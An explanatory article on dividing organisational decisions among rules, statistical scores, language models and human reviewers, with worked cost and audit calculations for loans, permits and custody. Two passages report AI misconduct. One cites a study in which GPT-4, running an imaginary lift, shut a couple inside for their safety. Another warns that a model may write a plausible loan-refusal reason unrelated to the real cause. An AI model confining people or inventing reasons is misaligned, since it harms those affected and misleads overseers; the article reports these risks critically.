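# Dividing decisions between rules, AI and human judgement

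## What separates rule-based decisions from judgement

Organisations make large numbers of decisions, such as who gets a permit, which invoice to pay and which patient a doctor should see first. Some follow from a procedure once the facts are known, while others need somebody to weigh doubtful evidence or competing aims. Most fall somewhere between these extremes on a decision-type spectrum. Dividing decisions between rules, AI and human judgement means choosing whether a fixed rule, a statistical model, a language model or a person should handle each kind of case, or each step within a case. (A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text.) Management scholars took up the question around 1960, when companies were buying their first computers. Lawyers have argued for much longer about the closely related question of how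 much a law should fix in advance and how much it should leave to the judge.

Deciding whether to issue a residents' parking permit is about as easy as official decisions get, because the whole procedure could fit on an index card. The council checks whether the applicant lives in the zone, whether the car's papers carry the same address and whether the fee has arrived. It can answer each question yes or no from a document, and it issues the permit if all three answers are yes.

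A bank can easily write a rule for personal loans, such as lending to anyone whose income and credit score are above set levels. But the bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay over the next five years, and it can't look that up in any document. Wherever it sets the cut-offs, it will turn away some people who would have repaid and lend to some who won't.

When separating parents cannot agree on where their child will live, an American judge usually has to decide which arrangement serves the child's best interests. The judge must predict how the child's life would go under two living arrangements, only one of which will happen. The decision also requires a view of what a good childhood is, and of whether stability matters more than, for example, a closer bond with one parent. A procedure such as "the older parent gets custody" would be easy to write and apply, but nobody would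 accept it. The harder task is writing a procedure whose answers people will support.

### Structured, unstructured and in between

The usual vocabulary comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence. In a 1960 book, he called decisions programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and routine and somebody has worked out a definite procedure for them. He called them nonprogrammed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential", which leaves the decision-maker to rely on general intelligence. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, point out that Simon described the two as opposite ends of a continuum, not as sharp categories. They replaced his terms with "structured" and "unstructured" because "programmed" made readers think of computers rather than the character of the problem.

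Simon also split decision-making into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, is searching for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one. The phases nest, because designing an option may turn up a new problem that needs its own intelligence, design and choice.

Gorry and Morton call a decision fully structured if a procedure can handle all three phases: finding the problem, producing the options and picking the best one. A decision is semi-structured if one or two of the phases are unstructured. Their example of a fully structured decision is restocking a warehouse when the company knows demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately.

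Put some numbers on it. A shop sells 7,200 boxes of printer paper a year, or 20 a day over 360 trading days, and its supplier delivers in five days. The shop must therefore reorder when stock falls to 20 × 5 = 100 boxes. That is the intelligence phase, and a computer can do it by counting. For the design phase there is a standard formula for the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods:

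Q = √(2DK/h)

D is yearly demand, K is the fixed cost of an order and h is the cost of keeping one box for a year. If K is $50 and h is $2, Q is 600 boxes. The shop then spends $600 a year on twelve orders and another $600 on storing an average of 300 boxes, for a total of $1,200. Ordering 300 boxes at a time would cost $1,500 a year. Little is left to decide in the choice phase, because the formula has already narrowed the options to one.

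Suppose the supplier's drivers may go on strike. Nobody can tell this from stock levels, so somebody has to read the trade press or talk to a driver and judge how bad the strike could get. Once that person has estimated the delay at, say, fifteen days instead of five, the reorder point rises to 300 boxes and the ordering procedure runs as before. The decision is now semi-structured, because only the intelligence phase requires judgement. For such cases, Gorry and Morton suggested that a person and the computer share the search and that the computer keep the design and the choice.

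The judgement could instead be needed in the choice phase. Suppose two suppliers can deliver, one cheaper and the other a struggling local employer. The computer can still spot the shortage and price both orders, but choosing between them requires a view of what the company owes the town. The product and the warehouse are the same as before, but the person is now needed at a different step. This is a good reason to apply "semi-structured" to the process by which somebody decides rather than to the problem, as *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999) does. On its account, a designer who leaves a step open postpones part of the decision until the system is in operation, giving up control in return for flexibility.

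Restocking was once an unstructured decision. Gorry and Morton write that a well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder, and the manager's skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971 the formula did better on average than most people for standard items, while the manager still handled the odd ones. Gorry and Morton described the line between structured and unstructured decisions as "moving down over time", as companies came to understand one decision after another well enough to hand it over. They expected that building computer systems to support managers would speed this up, because the analyst has to work out how the managers decide. They thought managers would not run out of work, since every solved problem leaves ten more waiting, but they offer no evidence for this.

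Gorry and Morton also separated a decision's structure from its importance, which Simon had combined by including "consequential" in his definition of nonprogrammed decisions. Choosing an oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is a strategic decision involving huge sums, but they thought simulation models would largely settle it. Deciding which job goes on which machine in a workshop this afternoon is small and routine, yet in 1971 there was no good automatic method for it. Keeping people on the important decisions and automating the minor ones therefore does not ensure that an organisation gives people and machines the work each does well.

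All of this treats a decision as the solution of a problem. *Making Choices Rational*, a critical study of Simon's influence on organisation theory and AI, describes several rival accounts. James March argued that people in organisations often ask what someone in their role should do in such a situation, without comparing consequences. In the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen, problems, solutions and participants meet more or less by accident when an occasion to choose arises. Robert Burgelman found that the strategy of the chip-maker Intel had shifted long before management formally decided to shift it. An analyst who tries to write down how such an organisation decides may invent a procedure that it never followed. The three phases can still serve as a design tool, but these accounts weaken the idea that the structure already exists for an analyst to find.

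### Four reasons to say that a decision needs judgement

"This needs human judgement" can mean that no rule exists, that the facts are uncertain, that the law grants discretion (authority to choose between several permissible outcomes), or that values conflict. In custody cases all four hold at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other decisions one can hold without the others.

| Decision | Does a rule exist? | Are the facts certain? | Is there discretion? | Do values conflict? |
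|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parking permit | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Permit for someone who splits the week between two homes | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| Loan by credit score | Yes | No, repayment lies in the future | Yes, the lender's own | Somewhat |
| Waiving the fee for a lost permit | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Refusing a benefit claim that arrived a day late because the claimant was in hospital, under a strict deadline | Yes | Yes | No | Strongly |
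| Child custody | No, only a general aim | No | Yes, a great deal | Strongly |

The late benefit claim is easy to automate, but it is hard to feel comfortable about doing so. The official has full discretion over whether to waive the fee, yet few people mind what he or she decides, and the council could easily replace that discretion with a rule that waives the fee for a first loss. Discretion is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a decision is. It can still be decisive in law. German law, for example, requires that a decision involve no discretion before it can be fully automated.

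The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better evidence or a better predictive model helps when the facts are uncertain, but not with the late claim, where the facts are already known. If a rule is missing and people agree on its aim, someone can draft one. If they disagree about the aim, more data or better drafting won't settle it, and somebody with the authority to do so has to choose between the aims.

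Even when a rule is clear and the facts are certain, it can be hard to say whether someone has broken it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about a flat whose owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots clearly breaks the rule. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks its wording but does the floor no harm, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. Experiments of this kind find that people rely on both the wording and the purpose of a rule when they judge whether someone has broken it. A parking office will eventually face similar cases, and a program that applies only the wording will decide them in ways most people consider wrong.

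### Rules and standards

Legal theory describes the spectrum in terms of rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, has its content fixed before a case arises, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", gets its content when somebody judges the case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) uses the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law requires the store to take reasonable care under the circumstances, rather than to mop up the spill within three minutes. The store learns what reasonable care meant when a court rules on a customer's fall.

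*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people trying to predict what the law will require and for the court that later applies it. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can find out what it requires more cheaply.

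If a rule costs $200,000 more to draft than a standard and saves $40 each time an official applies it, it recovers the extra cost after 5,000 cases. High volume therefore favours rules, which partly explains why parking permits have them. But this calculation ignores mistakes. A rule covers some cases it shouldn't and leaves out others it should cover, and these errors also increase with the number of cases.

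Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, and restates the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be simple, like "No vehicles over two metres", or intricate, like a tax code. Standards vary in the same way, since a court can weigh one circumstance or thirty. Computers handle intricate rules very well, so a law's complexity does not determine whether it suits automation or people. Traditionally, computers could not handle law whose content had not yet been decided.

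The arithmetic above implies that custody decisions should have moved to rules long ago, because courts hear so many cases. Mnookin (1975) was already exploring less discretionary standards in *Child-Custody Adjudication*. In *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, Scott and Emery (2014) ask why the best-interests standard has lasted despite its faults, chiefly that judges struggle to verify the facts it depends on. Part of their answer is political. American legislatures enacted the standard in the 1970s and 1980s with little controversy, since few people could object to a kindly aim and a list of factors. Proposals on joint custody, which had visible winners and losers, set off organised fights. Scott and Emery suggest that lawmakers may therefore prefer to keep a vague standard and let judges choose.

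Sometimes a rule is missing because the people with the authority to write one could not agree, not because the subject cannot be reduced to rules. A software team that later turns such a standard into a scoring formula may well not notice that it is taking a side in a dispute the legislature left open.

### What language models change

Simon (1973) went further than in his earlier book, writing that the boundary between well and ill structured problems is "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization". His paper, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six requirements that people had set for a well structured problem. It should have a definite test for solutions, which a machine can apply. The solver should be able to represent the start, the goal and everything in between, as well as the possible moves and any relevant knowledge. If the problem involves acting on the world,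 the solver's picture of the world should be accurate. All of this should take only a practicable amount of computation.

Hardly any problem passes as well structured. Even in chess, no player can compute the best move, so each has to rely on an estimate, and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon called chess well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. He took the same view of designing a house. The architect starts with almost no fixed requirements, but at any given moment is working on something fairly definite, such as a heating system that must keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Simon concluded that problems become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. Even the parking permit needed this preparation. Before anyone could write the index card, someone had to decide whether a student, or a carer who stays four nights a week,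 counts as a resident.

What is "practicable" depends on who is computing, so for Simon, a problem's structure depends partly on who is solving it. The line can therefore move in two ways. Somebody can write a better procedure, as happened with restocking, or a stronger solver can handle the problem as it stands. Language models are stronger solvers in this sense. A model given the phrase "reasonable care" and a description of the spill will return a verdict, although nobody has ever turned the phrase into a rule. Decisions without a rule, or at least a formula fitted to past cases, therefore no longer stay with a person by default, as they did when automation needed one.

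In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law every time on one choice-of-law problem, while US federal judges did so 52% of the time. AI models have more trouble with vaguer instructions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put an older model, GPT-4, in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. Later, although the wording of the laws had not changed, it let them out on the grounds that confinement now risked more harm than good.

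He and colleagues then tested two remedies from law on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite the ambiguous rules, and the other was to give the models instructions for interpreting them. Both made a panel of models agree significantly more often, though a panel can also agree on a bad interpretation.

Patel and colleagues tested the paradigm standard directly. They asked 26 language models from 2024 and 2025, and 500 people, for numbers in 25 legal situations, such as how long a traffic stop should take and how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable figure and the rest gave the ideal one. The models got no further facts and had to answer without showing their reasoning. Overall, the models' answers tracked the human ones. Patel and colleagues judge that no typical answer was wildly off,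 but that is hard to reconcile with their result on detaining an immigrant before removal from the country, where the median answer was 10 days among people and 90 among models. The models also gave 12 weeks as the time allowed before a criminal trial, compared with 6 for people, and 5% as the share of profits car makers should spend on extra safety features, compared with 15% for people.

The models may have answered 90 days because US immigration law gives the government a removal period of that length. They may also have been reciting a rule when they almost uniformly answered 24 hours to the question about landlords, since California's civil code presumes that much notice to be reasonable. Two other questions provide better evidence that models can apply a standard without a rule: how many weeks late a building project may run, and how many inappropriate remarks by a colleague should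 prompt a report. A statute is unlikely to supply either number, and none of the study's three statistical tests distinguished the models' answers from people's.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) treats this kind of ability as an opportunity, because the law constantly invokes what ordinary people find reasonable but rarely measures it. But judging reasonableness takes more than matching opinion. Whether a store acted reasonably depends both on how fast stores usually mop the floor and on how fast this one should have. In some fields, such as competition law, "unreasonable" was never meant to track public opinion.

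People's answers also varied far more than the models' did. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers clustered together. A standard exists so that a tenant with a newborn and a landlord with a burst pipe can get different answers. The models in this study were given no such facts, and a fuller description might well have made their answers vary more. If added detail doesn't do that, and enough disputes go to models that answer "24 hours", then 24 hours becomes the rule without a legislature or court having decided on it.

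## How automated and human layers fit together

A bank that lends to small firms can use a rule, a model and a loan officer on the same application by arranging them in a pipeline, the sequence of steps from intake to the final decision and any appeal. Each step, or layer, settles a case, changes it or passes it on. A full pipeline for loans might have seven layers.

| Layer | What it receives | What it may decide | What it passes on |
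|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | The application as it arrives | To send it back for a missing document | A complete file |
| Hard legal rules | The complete file | To refuse where the law leaves no choice | Every file that no rule settles |
| Statistical score | Fixed fields, such as income and past debts | To approve or refuse the clear cases | The unclear cases, with their scores |
| Language model | Accounts, letters and other free text | Usually nothing | Facts it has found, and warnings |
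| Human reviewer | The file, the score and the warnings | Any outcome the law and the bank's policy allow | A decision with reasons |
| Appeal | The decision and the applicant's objections | To confirm or reverse it | A final decision |
| Random audit | A sample of finished cases | Nothing, beyond correcting errors it finds | An estimate of how often each layer errs |

The order can vary. If the score needs a profit figure that appears only in a scanned set of accounts, the language model has to come first. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) explain why a pipeline might need both rules and a language model. Rules work well once somebody has established the facts, and a language model can help find facts buried in messy descriptions.

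One test of this used an invented 143-page rulebook for small-business insurance and 635 invented applications. In one example, a shop rents 12,000 square feet and sells groceries in the front half. The rulebook accepts grocery areas only below 5,000 square feet, so the system must work out that this one covers 6,000 and reject the application.

In a fifth of the applications, the decisive fact was missing and could not be found elsewhere, so the right answer was to refer the case to a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answering in a single step, was right on 56.7% of these, and giving it relevant passages from the rulebook did not help. When Richardson and colleagues split the work into stages, one of which looked for missing facts, the figure rose to 84.3%. A completeness check at the start is therefore not enough. The shopkeeper may have filled in every box on the form, and nobody will notice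 that the grocery area is missing until they find the rule about groceries.

In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) used real files from Austria's Erste Bank. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and checked 11 corporate loan applications against each rule. It found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about, and some the bank's reviewers had missed. It also raised false alarms, which Voboril did not count. Of the 396 checks, 290 were marked compliant and only 2 as needing manual review, but another 104 reported a breach, an exception or missing information. A reviewer therefore has nearly ten findings per application to look into, although some overlap.

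Appeals and audits both uncover mistakes after a decision, but they uncover different ones. Applicants rarely appeal against a loan they should not have received, and many people who were wrongly refused never complain. Measuring how often a layer wrongly approves or refuses applications therefore requires auditing a random sample of its decisions.

### When layers disagree

Zhong (2026), in *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, proposes a stack of legal constraints, internal policies and model scores, with conflicts resolved in the order "regulatory rejection > risk block > business approval". Suppose an applicant has an excellent credit score, a login pattern typical of fraud and a name on a sanctions list. The system would reject the applicant because of the sanctions match. Without that match, it would still block the application because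 suspected fraud outranks a good credit score. Zhong presents no data on how well the stack works.

In this order, a lower layer can add a refusal but can't lift one, so each extra check can only reduce approvals. If three layers each independently block 2% of good applicants, together they block 5.9%. The order also makes no provision for laws that require approval. That may be acceptable for payments, but someone who meets the conditions for a parking permit is entitled to one. A council using these layers would have to rank legal entitlement above its own risk blocks.

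Even a hard legal rule can depend on a score. Software decides whether the Jon Smyth on a form is the John Smith on the sanctions list by calculating how similar the two entries are. Zhong sets the threshold, the score at which a case moves from one layer to another, at 0.90. But in one of Zhong's examples a match below 0.90 goes to manual review, while in another a match of 0.86 leads to automatic approval. Zhong also lets staff adjust the threshold when there are too many false alarms. Zhong describes the legal rules as unchanged, and their wording is, but adjusting the threshold can change whom they stop.

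Several rules within one layer can also match the same case. Decision Model and Notation, a standard for writing rules as tables, has several ways of dealing with this. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* lists four that return a single answer:

- only one rule can ever match;
- several can match, provided they give the same answer;
- the first matching rule wins;
- the answer with the highest priority wins.

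The software company Red Hat notes that "first match wins" is common but not good practice, because the meaning of the table then depends on the order of its rows. Wijngaard, in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, reported another problem. For example, the first row might refuse anyone on a sanctions list and the second might approve anyone with a score above 0.6. If the result of the sanctions check hasn't arrived, an applicant with a score above 0.6 matches only the second row, and the table approves the loan. This is a good reason to put the completeness check first.

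### Five arrangements

Kaliardos and Hansman reviewed three formulas for dividing tasks between people and machines: giving each task to whichever does it better, automating whatever can be automated, and maximising some overall measure of value. They report little success with any of them in practice. Designers could rarely define what was best for the whole system, and automating one task changed the others. People left with the remaining tasks, such as watching a machine work, often became bored and lost track of what was going on. The type of decision is still a useful guide to which arrangement to try.

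Applying rules before scores works well when the law fixes some outcomes and the rest depend on a prediction, as with loans. The rules remove the cases in which a prediction would make no difference. This order does harm when a rule is only a rough substitute for judgement, because the cases it gets wrong, such as a claim filed a day late from a hospital bed, never reach anyone who could notice the error.

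Rules can also come after the model. Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 90 studies and could classify the design in 48. The most common design, found in 18, applies explicit decision logic to a model's output. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes a loan system of this kind. The system approves scores above 0.60, or above 0.75 for loans over 50,000, and a separate rule can then reject a legally restricted applicant. It calls a language model only if the score is missing or the stricter threshold applies. Neither case is a good use of a language model, because comparing a number with 0.75 takes one line of ordinary code, and a file with no score should have been sent back at the start.

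In routing by score, the model decides the clear cases and a person decides the rest. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues call the general approach "learning to abstain" in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. Routing by score suits the middle of the spectrum, where the facts are uncertain but there are many similar cases and the organisation eventually learns how they turned out. The organisation can then set the threshold by comparing costs. For a parking permit, a score would add errors, because the documents already settle the question. In custody cases, nobody observes how the child would have fared with the other parent, so a score could be based only on what earlier judges decided.

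With approve-only automation, the system can approve applications, but only a person can refuse them. This suits largely rule-bound decisions where most applicants qualify and a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. Canada has used it for visas. It is dangerous when approval releases money that the organisation can't recover, because fraudsters can keep applying until they learn what gets through. It also makes no sense when one person's gain is another's loss, as in a custody dispute, where granting custody to one parent means refusing it to the other.

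A second reader examines the same case as the first, and a disagreement triggers a closer look. This suits cases where the facts are hard to establish but a right answer exists, such as reading X-rays for breast cancer. If a doctor and a model each miss 10% of tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of tumours will get past both. Some tumours are usually hard for both to detect, so the real figure is higher. The benefit also shrinks if the doctor sees the model's answer first. For a parking permit, a second reader mostly adds expense. Where values conflict, the two readers may disagree without either having made a mistake.

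In the last arrangement, an AI drafts the decision and a person signs it. This works best for decisions that depend heavily on judgement and need written reasons, provided the signer has studied the case and reached a view before reading the draft. Otherwise the signer may accept the draft's choice between competing aims before thinking about it. In routine work, the main danger is volume. An official who signs 120 drafts in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including opening the file.

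If a lender uses a score to refuse a loan and a language model then writes the explanation, the model may produce a plausible reason, such as low income, that had little to do with the refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on US mortgage applications, leaves several legal questions open, including whether every reason a model drafts must be traceable to the application and who is accountable when a lender relies on another company's model.

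### Gathering, analysing, choosing and acting

"A person makes the final decision" can describe very different systems. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) applies the scheme to office work, where automated information may be just a sales dashboard.

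At one bank, a loan officer reads a firm's accounts, estimates whether it can repay and decides whether to lend. The computer only transfers the money. At a second bank, software also collects and summarises the accounts and calculates a score before the officer decides. Both banks can truthfully say that a person decides every loan, but the second officer may never see a fact that the software failed to collect.

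One of the two known exceptions that Voboril's system missed shows how this could happen. The new loan lacked covenants, which are promises by the borrower, for example to keep debt below a certain level. The file ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model failed to identify which loan they belonged to, so it raised no warning. An officer who read only the warnings would have had no reason to check the rest of the file, where they might have noticed that the new loan had no covenants.

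Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The second officer now has to check the software's work, and needs time and access to the original documents to do it. A designer who automates the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice to a person should therefore ask what that person can still find out independently.

### Ten thousand loan applications

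Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications in a month, all of them complete. Legal rules stop 1,000, a score settles 7,000 and loan officers decide the remaining 2,000. Call a decision wrong if a careful second examination of the file would change it. The score gets 1% of its cases wrong and the officers get 8% of theirs wrong:

- score: 7,000 × 0.01 = 70 errors
- officers: 2,000 × 0.08 = 160 errors

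The officers handle a fifth of the applications, the ones that the score couldn't settle, and make about 70% of the 230 errors. This doesn't mean that the score is better at the job. If it had decided those cases too and got 15% of them wrong, there would have been 370 errors in total.

The count also assumes the rules make no mistakes. If 3% of the applicants they stopped had a mistyped date of birth or shared a name with someone on a sanctions list, that would add 30 errors. No loan officer would see these errors, so the bank should audit some of these refusals too.

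Suppose the bank audits a random 5% of the score's decisions, or 350 files. On average it will find 3.5 errors. Correcting them hardly reduces the total number of errors, so the audit is useful mainly for what the bank can learn about the other 6,650 files, especially about drift, a change over time in the cases or in how well the score predicts them.

An audit of this size detects drift poorly, because chance alone will produce one error in some months and six in others. The bank might therefore raise an alarm only at eight or more errors, which would happen by chance about one month in forty. If the score's error rate then doubled to 2%, the bank would find seven errors on average and raise the alarm only 40% of the time. In most months it would not notice the 70 extra wrong decisions.

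Pooling three months of audits helps. With an alarm at 18 errors, which gives slightly fewer false alarms, the bank would detect a doubling that lasted all three months about 77% of the time. But by then some of the evidence would be three months old. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about the current error rate unless the organisation assumes some limit on how fast it can change. Deng also gives a formula for the smallest number of audits that could justify automation, in the best case where they find no errors at all:

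n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ)), rounded up

Here α is the highest error rate the organisation will accept, ρ is an allowance for change in the error rate since the audits, and δ is the accepted risk of approving a system that is over the limit. For a limit of 2% and a risk of 5%, the bank needs 149 error-free audits if it assumes no change. If the error rate could have risen by one percentage point since the audits, it needs 299. If the rate could have risen by two points, no number of audits is enough. The bank expects to find three or four errors, so it needs more audits than these minimums. Even if it found only three errors in its 350 files, it couldn't rule out a true rate of 2% with 95% confidence.

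More auditing uses up review capacity, the number of cases the available people can examine properly. Deng simulated this trade-off with records of online payments, assuming audit results arrived after three days. The system could automate a group of payments only when it had enough audit evidence, and people reviewed the rest.

| Share of payments audited | Share of all payments that people reviewed |
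|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing 5% provided too little evidence, so more payments stayed with people. At 20% and 30%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differed between datasets, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

Lenders have a harder time checking their decisions than payment companies do, because a borrower may take years to default and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The bank can re-examine files straight away, as in the example, and find misread documents and wrongly applied policies, but this can't show whether the score still predicts repayment. When incoming cases start to look different from earlier ones, Zhong recommends suspending automatic changes to the threshold and auditing more of the cases the model is confident about, which no person would otherwise see.

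## Calculating which cases should go to a person

In the example of the 10,000 loan applications, the bank used the score to decide the clear cases and sent the rest to loan officers. To determine which cases are clear enough, the bank can compare the expected cost of letting the model decide a case with the expected cost of deferral, which means passing the case to a person.

Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular case wrong, and L the cost of a wrong decision. Leaving the case to the model costs pL on average. A review costs c, and the reviewer gets the case wrong with probability h, so deferral costs c + hL. The bank should defer when

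pL > c + hL

or, dividing by L, when p > h + c/L.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, a review costs $5 and reviewers get 4% of cases wrong. The threshold for sending a case to a reviewer is then a model error probability of 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. But the cases that reach reviewers tend to be hard, and if reviewers get 20% of those wrong, the threshold rises to 0.25. A case that the model has a 15% chance of getting wrong should stay with the model, because a reviewer would be wrong more often on average and would cost $5.

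The classic version of this rule dates from 1970. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits C. K. Chow with working out when a program should decline to answer if declining carries an explicit penalty. In this notation, Chow's program declines when p > c/L, which is the rule above with a perfect reviewer (h = 0). In the example, the threshold would be 0.05, and a bank that used it with reviewers who err on 20% of hard cases would lose money, on average, by reviewing cases with p between 0.05 and 0.25.

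If h is the same for every case, Chow's rule still works, because the bank can add the reviewer's expected mistakes to the penalty for declining to decide. The rule fails when reviewers are good at some cases and bad at others.

A bank with several kinds of reviewer can make the same comparison. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that adds each expert's fee to the expected loss from that expert's mistakes and chooses the lowest total. The system can also buy extra information for the expert. Suppose a mistake costs $100 and the model errs 20% of the time, for an expected loss of $20. A junior officer who charges $5 and errs 12% of the time costs $17 in total, and a senior officer who charges $12 and errs 3% of the time costs $15. If a $4 credit report cuts the junior officer's error rate to 4%, that total falls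 to $13. The report might do little for the senior officer, so the bank has to choose the reviewer and the information together.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

Suppose a benefits office loses 100 when it pays someone who is ineligible, while refusing someone who is eligible does 400 worth of harm. A review costs 10 and is always right. If q is the probability that the applicant is ineligible, the expected costs are:

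- approve: 100q
- refuse: 400(1 − q)
- review: 10

Approval is cheapest when q is below 0.10, and refusal is cheapest when q is above 0.975. Everyone in between should go to a person. The office can therefore approve automatically when it is 90% sure, but needs to be 97.5% sure to refuse automatically. If a wrong refusal cost 10,000, the office could refuse automatically only when q is above 0.999. Few scores are reliable at that level, so the office might as well automate only approvals.

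Reviewers' mistakes narrow the middle zone. If reviewers wrongly decide 5% of cases among both eligible and ineligible applicants, a review costs 10 + 5q + 20(1 − q), and the zone shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.96. The lower end moves much further than the upper end because most applicants there are eligible, and wrongly refusing one costs 400.

### When there are too few reviewers

These thresholds assume that somebody is free to do the review. If more cases cross the threshold than people can examine, the bank should rank them by how much a review is expected to save, which is pL − c − hL. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank them by the saving per hour. With L still at $100:

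| Kind of case | Model's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Review time and cost | Saving per case | Saving per half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic accounts | 40% | 35% | 10 minutes, $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Unusual but well-documented business | 15% | 2% | 10 minutes, $5 | $8 | $24 |
| Large file with many subsidiaries | 35% | 5% | 30 minutes, $15 | $15 | $15 |

A bank that sent its officers the cases with the highest model error rates would start with the chaotic accounts, where they save nothing.

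Ranking works when cases arrive in a batch, but when they arrive one at a time, each deferral also makes later cases wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for the extra waiting to the penalty for the review. In its experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round.

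If cases never had to queue, the system should pass a case to a person whenever the model's chance of error exceeded 25%. For the last query of a run, the threshold is about 31% if no cases are waiting and 65% if four are, because the fifth case in line would wait about 13 more rounds, and the penalty for that wait is larger than the penalty for the review. A sensible system therefore accepts worse automated answers on a busy afternoon than on a quiet morning. That may be reasonable for a help desk, but it is harder to defend to someone whose benefit claim arrived at a busy time.

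If there is simply too much work, no threshold will help. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a service in which a chatbot tries every request first and one human agent handles the failures. Suppose one request arrives in each time slot, and half of all requests are about passwords. The chatbot fails on 10% of those, and the agent has a 50% chance of finishing one in a slot. The other half are billing disputes, where the chatbot fails on 80% and the agent has a 40% chance of finishing. The agent's workload is then

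0.5 × 0.1/0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8/0.4 = 1.1

slots of work for every slot that passes, so the backlog grows however the agent divides the time. If the load is below 1, the agent can keep up. Montanari and colleagues then calculate a "shadow price" for each type of request, the cost of adding one more to the agent's load, and the service can weigh that price against spending more on the chatbot. They tested their method only on invented data.

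### Learning to defer

The simplest router uses only the model's confidence, so it ignores differences in how well people do. David Madras and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with learning to defer, in which the system learns from examples both how to decide and when to hand a case to a person. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard form. Training minimises the team's total mistakes: the model's on the cases it keeps and the person's on the cases it hands over. The best router defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. This is the basic rule with c = 0, except that h varies from case to case.

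A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, so Mozannar and Sontag used a smoother substitute. If there are K possible answers, the model gets K + 1 outputs, and the extra one means "ask the person". On each training example, giving more weight to the true answer improves the model's score. If the person got that example right, giving more weight to asking improves it too.

An invented example shows why it can help to train the model and the router together. A bank has 500 applications from shops and 500 from farms. Its officers misjudge 20% of the shop applications and 6% of the farm applications. The bank can build a general model that misjudges 15% of each kind, or one that misjudges 5% of the shop applications and 40% of the farm applications. It has enough officers to decide 500 cases.

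| Design | Model's errors | Officers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, threshold on its confidence | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| General model, router that knows the officers' strengths | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Model and router trained together | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The general model is equally confident about shops and farms, so the threshold sends the officers a mixture of both. A better router sends all the farms to the officers. The second model is worse on its own, making 225 errors over all 1,000 cases compared with the general model's 150. It is the better choice only when the officers handle the farms.

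For this kind of training, every example needs the input, the true answer and the person's answer. A typical bank has officers' decisions only on the files that officers saw, and it knows about repayment only for the loans it made. If it substitutes the officers' decisions for the missing true answers, the officers will appear never to make mistakes and the router will defer to them far too often.

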